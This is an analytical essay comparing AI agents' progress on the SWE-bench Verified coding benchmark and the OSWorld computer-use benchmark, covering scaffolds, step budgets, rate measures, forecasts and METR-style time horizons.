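The step budget therefore affects the apparent rate of progress as well as the scores themselves. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement is 15.8 points at 15 steps and 27.3 points at 100. Comparing early OSWorld scores with recent ones mixes the two budgets, since Xie and colleagues' first experiments allowed 15 steps and most current runs allow 100. The larger budget adds 20 points to Claude Sonnet 4.5's score. It would probably have added less for the models of April 2024, so mixing the budgets makes the later rise look steeper than it would at any fixed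 budget.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two scores from October 2024 (14.9%, and 22.0% with more steps) show the same problem. LLM Stats lists them under separate benchmarks, *OSWorld Screenshot-only* and *OSWorld Extended*, each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its only entry. Listing them separately at least keeps readers from mistaking the higher score for an improvement in the model.

Coding runs can have limits too, but these may be too high to matter. Epoch AI caps the amount of text a model can read and write on each SWE-bench task, and has seen models reach the cap only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop. Some of the early gap between the benchmarks may therefore have come from stopping computer-use agents before they finished.

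Matching the number of steps doesn't fully solve the problem, because a step can contain different amounts of work. Some scaffolds allow one click per step, while others let the model send a batch of clicks and keystrokes together or replace them with a single command. The GBOX Agent framework scored 64.2% on OSWorld-Verified with 15 steps, more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored with 100. It may have worked more efficiently, or each of its steps may have done more. For *OSWorld 2.0*, Steel.dev lists how each model calls its tools alongside the step budget of 500.

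### What the agent sees and whether it can run code

An agent that gets OSWorld's accessibility tree needs less skill at reading the screen than one that has only screenshots, because the tree gives the positions of buttons as text. None of the leading entries on the official list use the tree. AutoGLM-OS-9B scored 47.3% at 50 steps with it in August 2025, and a September version scored 48.0% without it. By then, removing the tree did not visibly lower this system's score. The agent's input is still worth checking for scores from 2024.

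The official list also records whether an agent can run code as one of its actions. Most of the highest-scoring frameworks allow this, but it doesn't guarantee a better score. With Claude Opus 4.5 and 100 steps, UiPath's framework scored 67.1% without code, and Agent S3 scored 66.0% with it. Two other frameworks that allow code, HIPPO Agent and VLAA-GUI, reached 74.5% and 76.3%.

### A model alone and inside a framework

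Besides frameworks, Xie and colleagues recognise two kinds of single model: general models, which have broad abilities that include using a computer when prompted, and specialised models, which developers train mainly to use computers. In a framework, one model often plans the task and another finds the right place on the screen.

The table compares each model's score on its own with that of the best framework on the official list that uses the same model and makes one attempt per task, and gives the difference between them. Only the o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rows have an official score for the model alone. The other model-alone scores, including a second one for Sonnet 4.6, come from Anthropic.

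| Model | Alone | In a framework | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 23.0% | 56.0% (Agent S2.5) | 33.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | 76.3% (VLAA-GUI) | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1%; 78.5% with Anthropic's revised scaffold | 81.5% (Pointer Agent) | 9.4; 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 78.3% (OpenAPA) | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0%; rescored 82.8% | 83.6% (Pointer Agent) | 5.6; 0.8 |

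The extreme case is o3, a strong reasoning model that did badly when it had to operate the screen on its own. XLANG Lab observes that frameworks can greatly improve reasoning models that weren't trained specifically for computer use. Models with that training appear to gain less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34.5% on the original OSWorld with Agent S2, an earlier framework, according to Steel.dev. The model alone later scored 35.8% on OSWorld-Verified, also with 50 steps.

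Frameworks also seem to add less as models improve, at least when the gain is measured in percentage points. In August 2025, the best framework led the best single model by 17 points (60.8% against 43.9%). A year later, the lead was 4 points (90.2% against 86.0%). But in both cases the framework failed about 30% fewer tasks than the model. When the model already scores high, removing the same share of failures adds fewer points.

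### MacAgentBench

The official OSWorld list collects systems that different teams built and tuned. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more controlled comparison, testing the same models in three scaffolds on the same tasks. The researchers started with 169 tasks and turned each into four variants with different wording and details, such as file names, for a total of 676 tasks in 25 macOS applications. About 60% of the tasks involve both the graphical interface and the command line. Scripts check the final state of the machine, and each attempt is limited to 50 steps.

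The simplest scaffold gives the model only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The second is Agent S3. The third is OpenClaw, which runs inside the Mac and adds a command line, AppleScript (Apple's language for controlling applications) and a library of skills, or ready-made instructions for common jobs. These are the shares of tasks that three leading models solved in a single attempt:

| Model | Screen control only | Agent S3 | OpenClaw |
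|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.2% | 54.3% | 63.3% |

OpenClaw adds 34.5 points to Claude's score and only 2.3 to GPT-5.4's, so no single correction for the scaffold could work for both models. GPT-5.4 leads by 19 points with screen control alone, but Claude leads by 13 in OpenClaw.

Claude's 39.2% may also reflect the simple scaffold as much as Claude's ability to use a screen. On tasks that span several applications, the researchers score separate checkpoints. Claude passed none of the checkpoints that involved system settings, while Qwen3VL-32B, a much weaker model overall, passed 55% of them. That looks more like a mismatch between Claude and the scaffold than a lack of ability.

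Fu and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's lead mainly to its skill library. On tasks that the library covers, Claude scored 89.4% in OpenClaw, 84.3% in Agent S3 and 55.9% with screen control. On tasks it doesn't cover, the scores were 45.6%, 48.8% and 16.2%. The explanation fits the comparison with Agent S3 well, because OpenClaw leads Agent S3 only on the tasks the library covers.

That explanation works less well for Claude's large gain over screen control, which is 33.5 points on the covered tasks and still 29.4 points on the others. The covered tasks also seem easier in general, since Claude did far better on them even in the scaffolds without a skill library. Most of Claude's gain more likely comes from access to the command line and AppleScript, although the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that access.

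The paper also reports that five of the eight models did worse in OpenClaw than with screen control on the uncovered tasks. Two of the five couldn't produce commands in OpenClaw's format and scored zero on everything, and two others fell behind by less than 3 points. The fifth, GPT-5.4, fell much further behind, scoring 33.8% in OpenClaw and 45.6% with screen control. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents*, a news summary of the study, concludes that OpenClaw "lost its edge completely" on these tasks, but that isn't true of Claude or Gemini.

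The study's other main result concerns reliability. Claude in OpenClaw solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts but only 58.6% every time. If every task had the same 73.7% chance of success on each attempt, those figures would be about 99.5% and 29.5%. Instead, Claude reliably solved some tasks, failed others on all four attempts (about 15%), and was inconsistent on the remaining 27% or so. GPT-5.4 solved nearly as many tasks at least once (82.8%) but only 38.5% every time.

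The published percentages for four attempts correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 169 (85.2% is 144 tasks, and 58.6% is 99). This suggests the four attempts were the four variants of each original task. If so, some of the inconsistency comes from differences in wording and details between the variants, and four attempts at an identical task might have agreed more often.

### Whether coding gained from scaffolds first

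The dates suggest that gains from scaffolding came earlier in coding than in computer use. By August 2024, better scaffolds had already raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite tenfold. The clearest gain of this kind on OSWorld came in July 2025, when o3's score rose from 23% to 56%. In the same month, mini-SWE-agent reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified with almost no scaffolding. By then, coding models largely no longer needed elaborate scaffolds, while some computer-use agents still depended on them.

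This probably made progress in computer use seem to come later than it would have if both fields had developed their scaffolds at the same time. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect. Measuring it would require running 2024 models in current scaffolds on both benchmarks, and the results could be disappointing because those models might not be able to use the newer tools.

Scaffolds can't account for the whole gap, however. In the summer of 2025, the 65% coding score with mini-SWE-agent was 21 points above the 43.9% scored by the best single model on OSWorld-Verified. The best published results of any kind were 74.9% for coding and 60.8% for computer use, a gap of 14 points. Coding was clearly ahead whether both sides had simple scaffolds or the best available ones. Comparing the best coding result with the best single computer-use model would give a gap of 31 points, but around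 half of that would come from the mismatch in scaffolds.

### What to match before comparing two scores

For two scores on the same benchmark, an analyst should match at least these conditions, or state which of them differ:

- **The scaffold and its version.** If the scaffolds differ, a model that has scores in both can show roughly how much that matters, but only for that model.
- **What the agent sees and can do.** This includes screenshots or the accessibility tree, permission to run code, and any library of ready-made skills.
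- **The limits.** A step budget needs a note on how much one step can contain. For coding, the limit on text matters more.
- **The number of attempts.** An average over five runs is still a single-attempt score. The best of five is not, and neither is the share of tasks solved at least once.
- **The model's own settings.** Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum level of effort in most cases and left its safeguards on. When the safeguards intervened, older Claude models completed the tasks, so some of its benchmark scores don't belong to one model alone.

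A comparison between a coding score and a computer-use score can never meet all of these conditions, because no scaffold is the same for both kinds of work. The closest option is to compare single attempts in simple scaffolds with each other, and to compare the best systems separately.

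## Choosing a measure of the rate of progress

There are several reasonable ways to calculate a rate of progress from comparable scores on two dates. Between October 2024 and May 2026, Anthropic's models went from 49.0% to 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 22.0% to 83.4% on the two versions of OSWorld. By this measure, computer use improved much faster, at about 38 percentage points a year compared with 25 for coding. Other measures show a smaller lead, and one puts coding ahead if the comparison ends a few weeks later. The log-odds, annual rates and lags below are calculated from published scores rather than reported by any source.

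### Percentage points per year

The simplest measure is the change in score divided by the time it took:

(p₂ − p₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the scores at the start and end, and t₁ and t₂ are the dates in years. The result is easy to interpret as how many more tasks out of every 100 an agent completes after a year. Calculating it also requires no theory of how ability relates to scores.

Percentage points gained per month fail as a guide to speed because no score can go above 100%. A reader commenting on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, a July 2025 blog post, listed the SWE-bench Verified scores of successive Claude Sonnet models: 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October 2024, 62.3% in February 2025 and 72.7% in May 2025. The scores rose fairly steadily, by about 3.5 points a month, and the reader extended the line to 83% by the end of August. The best published score in August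 was 74.9%. The same line would have passed 100% in January 2026.

### Change in log-odds per year

Scores usually rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, even when an agent's ability improves at a constant rate. This happens because an improvement mostly helps on tasks that the agent is close to solving. At a score of 5%, most tasks are far out of reach, so a slightly better agent gains little. Around 50%, many tasks are within reach, so the same improvement lets the agent solve many more. At 95%, the agent has already solved most of the tasks that the improvement would have helped with.

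A standard way to model this gives the agent an ability a and the task a difficulty d, and sets the chance of success at

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Rearranging gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d. The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. In this model, equal gains in ability always add equal amounts to the log-odds, wherever the agent starts. The second measure is therefore

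[ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))] / (t₂ − t₁)

A gain of 1 in log-odds raises an agent's score from 5% to 12.5% (7.5 percentage points), from 50% to 73% (23 points), or from 90% to 96% (6 points).

Log-odds also have problems. Near the top of the scale, solving a few more tasks produces a large gain in log-odds. Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and Fable 5 scored 95.0%. That is a difference of two or three tasks out of 500, but in log-odds it equals a rise from 50% to almost 53%. The formula also assumes that a perfect agent would score 100%, which isn't true if some tasks are faulty.

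A unit of log-odds may also represent different amounts of ability on different benchmarks. If all of a benchmark's tasks were about equally hard, a modest improvement could take an agent from failing most of them to passing most of them. If the tasks ranged from trivial to nearly impossible, the same improvement would let the agent pass only a few more. The formula can account for this by multiplying a − d by a constant that is larger when the difficulties are closer together. Nobody seems to have estimated that constant for these two benchmarks on a common scale. Epoch AI notes that the median OSWorld task needs only six actions and that just 5% need more than 50. If number of actions is a fair guide to difficulty, most of the tasks are similarly hard, and OSWorld's log-odds would rise quickly for that reason alone.

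Log-odds also do not make forecasting reliable. Extending the Claude Sonnet scores in a straight line on the log-odds scale gives about 81% for the end of August 2025, only slightly better than the reader's 83%.

### Lag at a fixed score

The third measure compares dates. For a chosen score s, the lag is

L(s) = (date computer use first reached s) − (date coding first reached s)

Comparing both benchmarks at the same score avoids much of the problem with comparing points, because neither is on a steeper part of the scale than the other. It also distinguishes a late start from slow progress. The lag stays the same from one score to the next if computer use improves as fast as coding did, shrinks if it improves faster, and grows if it improves more slowly.

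Its main weakness is that it assumes a score of 70% means the same on both benchmarks. Lags also depend on when companies release models, since a score can only be reached on the day a model is announced. A lag can't be measured until models have reached the score on both benchmarks. No single model has reached 90% on OSWorld-Verified, so the comparison can't yet include the most recent coding gains.

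### One developer's models

Anthropic's two models from the opening example show how much the measure matters. *Claude Opus 4.8 Release, Benchmarks And More* (Chavez, 2026) gives the later model's release date as 28 May 2026, about 1.6 years after that of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| | SWE-bench Verified | OSWorld, from 22.0% | OSWorld, from 14.9% (fewer steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in points | 39.6 | 61.4 | 68.5 |
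| Points per year | 25 | 38 | 43 |
| Change in log-odds | 2.09 | 2.88 | 3.36 |
| Log-odds per year | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Computer use progressed faster on both measures. With a starting score of 22.0%, its rate of progress was 55% higher in points and 38% higher in log-odds. That starting score came from a larger step budget and is the fairer comparison for Opus 4.8.

However, the OSWorld columns start on the original benchmark and end on OSWorld-Verified. *Checking in on AI-2027* (October 2025), a blog post, offers a way to adjust for the change because it gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on both versions, 28% on the original and about 36% on the revision. The three other models with scores on both versions all scored lower on the revision, so the revision, or the way XLANG Lab ran it, seems to have favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

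Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet has scores on both versions, an analyst can measure the gain up to that model on the old version, measure the gain after it on the new version, and add the two. This excludes the 8-point jump between versions. Computer use then gains 53.8 points and 2.53 log-odds, compared with 39.6 points and 2.09 log-odds for coding, and the lead of computer use in log-odds falls from 38% to 21%.

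### How the window changes the answer

Splitting the period at Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 shows when scores on each kind of task rose most. The last row replaces Opus 4.8 with Fable 5, which came out within weeks of it.

| From and to | Coding, points | Computer use, points | Coding, log-odds | Computer use, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024) to 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | 13.3 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
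| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 18.6 | 30.7 | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 7.7 | 17.1 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 (Jun 2026) | 14.1 | 18.7 | 1.50 | 1.06 |

Someone writing in early 2025 had good reason to think coding was improving faster than computer use. In the four months to February, coding gained more than twice as many points, and it also gained more in log-odds. But the result depends on the step budget. If computer use starts from 14.9% instead of 22.0%, it gains 13.1 points and 0.80 log-odds, which ties with coding in points and beats it in log-odds. *Checking in on AI-2027* doesn't give the step budget behind the 28%, but 22.0% is probably the better match, since evaluators were moving to larger budgets.

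From February to November 2025, computer use improved faster than coding in both points and log-odds. Coding had by then passed 60% and was reaching the range where points are harder to gain, while computer use was crossing the middle of the scale. This explains some of the difference in points but not the difference in log-odds.

After November 2025, which benchmark shows faster progress depends on the model that ends the window. With Opus 4.8, computer use gains more in both percentage points and log-odds. With Fable 5, computer use still gains more percentage points, but coding gains far more in log-odds, because raising a coding score from 80.9% to 95.0% removes nearly three-quarters of the remaining failures. Over the whole period from October 2024, coding gains 2.98 log-odds and computer use 2.65 if the window ends with Fable 5, but computer use gains more if it ends with Opus 4.8.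 There is no neutral reason to prefer either model. Opus 4.8 continues the line that began with Opus 4.5, and Fable 5 was stronger on both benchmarks.

The computer-use gains in the last two rows also include the effect of Anthropic's change of scaffold. The correction for Opus 4.7 was about 5 points. Adding 5 points to Opus 4.5's score reduces the computer-use gain between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 from 0.94 to about 0.70, not far above the coding gain of 0.61.

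### Sampling error

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the tasks its makers could have chosen, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. The usual estimate of this uncertainty, the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of tasks. At a score of 80%, it is 1.8 points for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 2.1 points for OSWorld's 361. A common rule of thumb is to allow about two standard errors either way, so a score of 80% on OSWorld could stand for anything from about 76% to 84% on tasks of that kind.

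Repeating the test doesn't remove this error. The jc-aiwiki page *Claude Opus 4.8*, citing Anthropic's system card, describes the model's 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified as an average over five trials. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but all five trials used the same 500 tasks.

Differences between successive models are often too small to mean much. Opus 4.7 (rescored) and Opus 4.8 differ by about five tasks on SWE-bench Verified and two on OSWorld-Verified. These differences are noise, so they cannot show which field is progressing faster.

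The gap between the benchmarks is also uncertain. For Opus 4.8 it is 5.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.4, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to almost 10 points. Fable 5's gap of 10 points is clearly greater than zero.

The errors are larger still for differences between rates, which combine four scores. All four log-odds differences in the table above are less than twice their standard errors, including the two conflicting results for 2026 and the computer-use lead over the whole period to Opus 4.8 (2.53 against 2.09). The early lead for coding is about one standard error. These estimates treat all the scores as independent, which somewhat overstates the error because successive models faced many of the same tasks. Even so, the log-odds differences are too uncertain to show which field moved faster. In points, the computer-use leads in the second and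 third rows exceed two standard errors, but measuring in points favours whichever benchmark is in the middle of its range.

### Lags at 50%, 70% and 80%

Anthropic's models give well-matched pairs at all three scores. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% on coding, and Opus 4.6 scored the same on computer use.

| Score passed | Coding | Computer use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 (62.3%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sep 2025 (61.4%) | 7 months |
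| 70% | Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 (72.7%) | Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 (72.7%) | 9 months |
| 80% | Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 (80.9%) | Claude Opus 4.7, Apr 2026 (82.8%, rescored) | 5 months |

The first lag is sensitive to small differences in score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% on coding in October 2024, and one more point would have made the lag 11 months. Interpolating linearly between releases reduces this sensitivity and gives lags of about 8 months at both 50% and 70%, and 5 or 6 months at 80%. Computer use therefore seems to have risen from 50% to 70% about as fast as coding had, and from 70% to 80% somewhat faster, though part of that faster rise came from the new scaffold.

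The lags are different when comparing the best systems of any kind, because coding agents were choosing among several attempts early on. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best SWE-bench Verified score as 55.0% around the end of 2024, and then 71.7% once OpenAI had announced o3. In the official results that Yutori reproduces, the first OSWorld-Verified entries above 50% date from 28 July 2025, and the first above 70% from 11 December. Scores on OSWorld-Verified therefore passed 50% about 7 months later than on SWE-bench Verified, and 70% about 12 months later. Anthropic reported 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Sonnet 4 with parallel attempts in May 2025, and the official OSWorld-Verified list first passed 80% in April 2026, 11 months later.

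In this version of the comparison, the lag was longer at a score of 70% than at 50%, as it would be if coding progressed faster. Much of the increase comes from o3, which OpenAI announced months before releasing it. If the lag at 70% is instead counted from February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3% with parallel attempts, it is 10 months rather than 12. The lag still doesn't shrink as it does for Anthropic's single attempts, so that shrinkage could be partly a result of leaving out the best coding systems.

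### What forecasters expected

Forecasts offer an outside check, because forecasters couldn't choose a window or a measure to suit the outcome. The best known for both benchmarks come from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. Its footnotes, which appear in a copy Manuel posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that agents in "mid 2025" would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld. A later footnote gives 80% on OSWorld for Agent-1, a fictional model released in early 2026. A co-author of the scenario commented on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* that such figures referred to the end of each period, so "mid 2025" meant the end of August.

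The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, graded it in February 2026. Its post, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, describes progress on SWE-bench Verified as surprisingly slow. It says the best score rose only from 72% to 74.5%, with Claude Opus 4.1, though OpenAI's 74.9% from the same month as Claude's score is slightly higher. The 2.5-point gain is about a fifth of the 13 points predicted. The post's headline figure, that quantitative progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, covers 15 predictions on subjects ranging from computing power to revenue, so it doesn't measure coding progress alone.

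The post's text doesn't discuss OSWorld, and leaves the individual results to a linked spreadsheet. The same arithmetic gives very different answers for different kinds of system. The scenario forecast a rise of 27 points from the 38% scored by Operator, OpenAI's computer-use product. By the end of August 2025, the framework CoACT-1 had covered 84% of that rise, scoring 60.8% on OSWorld-Verified. The best single model on the official list, AutoGLM-OS-9B, had covered about a third of it, with a score of 47.3%. Claude Sonnet 4, the best general model at 43.9%, had covered 22%, about the same share as for coding.

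The starting score matters as much for coding. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* took 65%, not 72%, as the best SWE-bench Verified score at the time of the forecast. From that starting point, the score had risen by about half the expected amount by July.

Measuring how late each prediction came true avoids the choice of starting score. An agent first passed 65% on the official OSWorld-Verified list at the beginning of October 2025, about a month late, and Opus 4.5 passed 65% as a single model in November. Among the coding scores collected earlier, none passed 85% in a single attempt until April 2026, more than seven months late. The 80% OSWorld prediction came true on 20 April 2026, which was on time if "early 2026" includes all of April.

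The comparison above uses a forecast for the original OSWorld but scores from the revised version. *Checking in on AI-2027* treats the two as interchangeable, noting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose on the revised version while Operator's fell. A commenter there disagreed and estimated that the best score on the original version would have been about 56% in October 2025. If that is right, computer use was also well behind the forecast, and it differed less from coding than the comparison suggests.

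An AI Digest survey found a similar pattern in a much larger group. Epoch AI's analysis covers 421 people who forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. For OSWorld, their median forecast was 60%, and the result was 72.6%, from a framework that chose among ten attempts. Epoch AI had first used 66.3%, which would also have beaten the forecast. So people who followed AI closely overestimated progress in coding and underestimated it in computer use. Some had expected companies to train specifically for SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI finds it puzzling that scores didn't end closer to 90%.

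The claim that computer use trails coding can be read in three ways, and the reading about timing has the most support so far. Computer use passed each score 5 to 12 months after coding did, whichever systems are compared. The claim about level also holds, although for Opus 4.8 the gap is barely larger than sampling error. The claim about rate, that coding is advancing faster, is supported by the months before February 2025, the growing lag among the best systems and Fable 5's log-odds. Most of the other comparisons show computer use advancing faster, and the log-odds differences are too uncertain to settle the question. The scores on these two benchmarks therefore don't establish that coding is improving faster.

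## Correcting for how long and how hard the tasks are

A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, while a typical SWE-bench Verified task takes a software engineer about 20 minutes. The lags of 5 to 12 months between equal scores therefore come from comparing short desktop tasks with much longer coding tasks. Adjusting for task length makes computer use look further behind coding, but it provides little evidence about which is improving faster.

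### How long the tasks take people

Xie and colleagues timed people on every OSWorld task and found a median of 111.94 seconds, though a significant number took 15 minutes or more. The participants were computer-science students with basic computer skills who had not seen the tasks or the software before. Experienced users would probably have been faster.

The task times for SWE-bench Verified are estimates. The developers who screened the tasks also sorted them into four time bands. OpenAI asked them to estimate how long an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code would need to understand the problem, find a solution and write it.

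| Estimated time | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 39% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 52% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 1% |

OpenAI published the count for the first band and a total of 45 tasks over an hour, which leaves 259 for the second band. The split of the 45 comes from Vals AI, which runs its own tests of AI models. Vals AI counts 194 tasks in the first band and 261 in the second, but these differences are too small to matter.

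The bands don't give an exact median, but it falls about a fifth of the way through the tasks in the second band. That puts it at about 20 minutes if those tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, or about 24 minutes on a linear scale.

The coding tasks are probably even longer, relative to the computer-use tasks, than these medians suggest. The OSWorld times come from people learning the software as they went, while the SWE-bench estimates assume an engineer who knows the code and can find the answer. According to Epoch AI, METR also found the SWE-bench estimates too optimistic.

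### From a score to a time horizon

Estimating a model's 50% time horizon requires a rule for how success falls as tasks get longer. METR uses

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the agent's horizon. When t equals h, the right side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds by β. This is the earlier model of ability and difficulty, with the task's length standing in for its difficulty.

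On METR's own software tasks, β averages about 0.6. With that value, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on about 95% of two-minute tasks, 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

METR can estimate both β and h when it knows how an agent did on tasks of different lengths. Many public leaderboards give only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both. For those benchmarks, METR assumed a β of 0.6 in its cross-domain study of July 2025, then searched for the horizon h at which the predicted success rate, averaged over all the benchmark's tasks, matched the published score.

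METR tested this shortcut on its own software tasks, where it could compare the results with those of the full method. The two horizons always agreed within a factor of two and usually within 25%. The shortcut did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The true β there is much higher than 0.6, so the shortcut made horizons appear to grow faster than they had. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so its computer-use results depend on a β it measured on software.

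METR also lengthened the OSWorld times. Since people completed only 72.36% of the tasks, it divided each time by 0.7236 to estimate the total time people would spend before one of them succeeded. This raised the median from 112 seconds to 155. METR did not adjust the times for its own software tasks, because many people had failed those for reasons that don't apply to models, such as lacking the relevant expertise. It notes that its software horizons may therefore be too short compared with the others, in which case the true gap is somewhat wider than reported.

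### METR's comparison across domains

The study applied this model to existing benchmarks in several fields. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates, which explains the two-year lag. A 50-fold difference is between five and six doublings, which take almost two years at four months per doubling.

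METR considered poor tooling as one possible cause. Xie and colleagues had examined 550 failed attempts on OSWorld and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. But METR found a similar gap on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks for which agents received the page's underlying structure as text, so inaccurate clicks can't easily explain the whole gap.

METR warns that these estimates can be far off when an agent's horizon is much longer or shorter than the benchmark's typical task. It also notes that leaderboards mix scaffolds, so some of the apparent growth may not come from the models. OSWorld was its only example of a domain with short horizons, so METR could not tell whether domains that start behind tend to catch up. The data also predate OSWorld-Verified.

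A more basic problem is that length doesn't always predict difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relation between a job's price and whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, although price should roughly reflect the work involved. Video length was also a poor predictor of how hard questions about a video were. Epoch AI adds that horizons depend heavily on the domain. A similar analysis of chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, which would have been a poor guide to the other work they could do.

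METR doesn't appear to have updated the comparison since. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR revised several times in 2026, still refers readers to the earlier study for domains other than software.

### A worked example

A rough version of METR's method shows what happened after its data ended. The horizons below are calculated from published scores and do not come from any source. They treat every task as having the median length, which is 155 seconds for OSWorld and 20 minutes for SWE-bench Verified, and assume a β of 0.6 for both. The formula then becomes

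h = t × 2^(log-odds / 0.6)

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, which is a log-odds of 1.61. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.7 doublings, and doubling 155 seconds 2.7 times gives about 17 minutes.

| Model | Coding score | Coding horizon | Computer-use score | Computer-use horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024), fewer steps | 49.0% | 19 minutes | 14.9% | 21 seconds | 55 |
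| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024), more steps | 49.0% | 19 minutes | 22.0% | 36 seconds | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 88.6% | 3.6 hours | 83.4% | 17 minutes | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Jun 2026) | 95.0% | 10 hours | 85.0% | 19 minutes | 31 |

Opus 4.8's two scores are about 5 points apart, but its coding horizon is 13 times as long as its computer-use horizon. Most of that ratio comes from the difference in task length. The median coding task is almost 8 times as long as the median computer-use task, so a model with the same score on both benchmarks would still have a coding horizon almost 8 times as long.

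The lag is also much longer when measured by time horizon than at equal scores. In May 2026, Opus 4.8 reached a computer-use horizon of 17 minutes, slightly less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coding horizon of 19 minutes in October 2024. Computer use was therefore at least 19 months behind, which is closer to METR's figure of two years.

In this example, a horizon's growth depends only on the change in log-odds, because the task length is the same at the start and the end and cancels out. The example therefore only restates the log-odds gains as doublings, so the fall in the ratio from 55 to 13 adds no evidence that computer use is catching up beyond the earlier comparison of rates.

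It also has the same weaknesses as that comparison. Starting from the score with the larger step budget lowers the first ratio to 32. Leaving out the jump between the two versions of OSWorld lowers it to about 21, and a fall from 21 to 13 is within sampling error. If the comparison ends with Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.8, the final ratio is 31, so there is no sign of catching up.

Using the median task length instead of the full range has a smaller effect. If tasks in the four SWE-bench bands take 7.5 minutes, 30 minutes, two hours and six hours, fitting the curve to all four bands leaves Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coding horizon at 19 minutes and raises Opus 4.8's from 3.6 hours to about 4.6. Including OSWorld's long tail of slower tasks would probably raise its later horizon too.

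### A different yardstick for coding

METR's own software horizons allow a comparison that doesn't rely on SWE-bench Verified. Its revised estimates, published in January 2026, include two of the models with OSWorld-Verified scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | 60 minutes | 320 minutes | 2.4 |
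| SWE-bench Verified, rough method | 36 minutes | 106 minutes | 1.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified, rough method | 79 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 2.1 |

The ratio of coding to computer use falls from 27 to 19 over these nine months if coding is measured with SWE-bench Verified, but rises from 46 to 57 if it is measured with METR's tasks. Computer use therefore catches up in the first comparison and falls slightly further behind in the second, even though both use the same computer-use scores.

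The second result is much too uncertain to show that the gap widened. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which alone would allow a ratio from 30 to about 130. METR also lowered its recent estimates somewhat in March 2026 after finding a mistake, which would bring the second ratio closer to the first.

Still, METR's tasks are worth taking seriously as a measure of progress because they include 31 that would take a person at least eight hours, while SWE-bench Verified has only three that would take more than four. A model that improves mainly on long tasks would therefore gain little on SWE-bench Verified. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

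The choice of tasks can also change the trend within METR's own work. The January revision added 73 tasks and removed 15, and METR also moved to new testing software. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimate for a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mostly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Since two versions of the same suite can differ this much, it is unsurprising that two different coding benchmarks give different trends.

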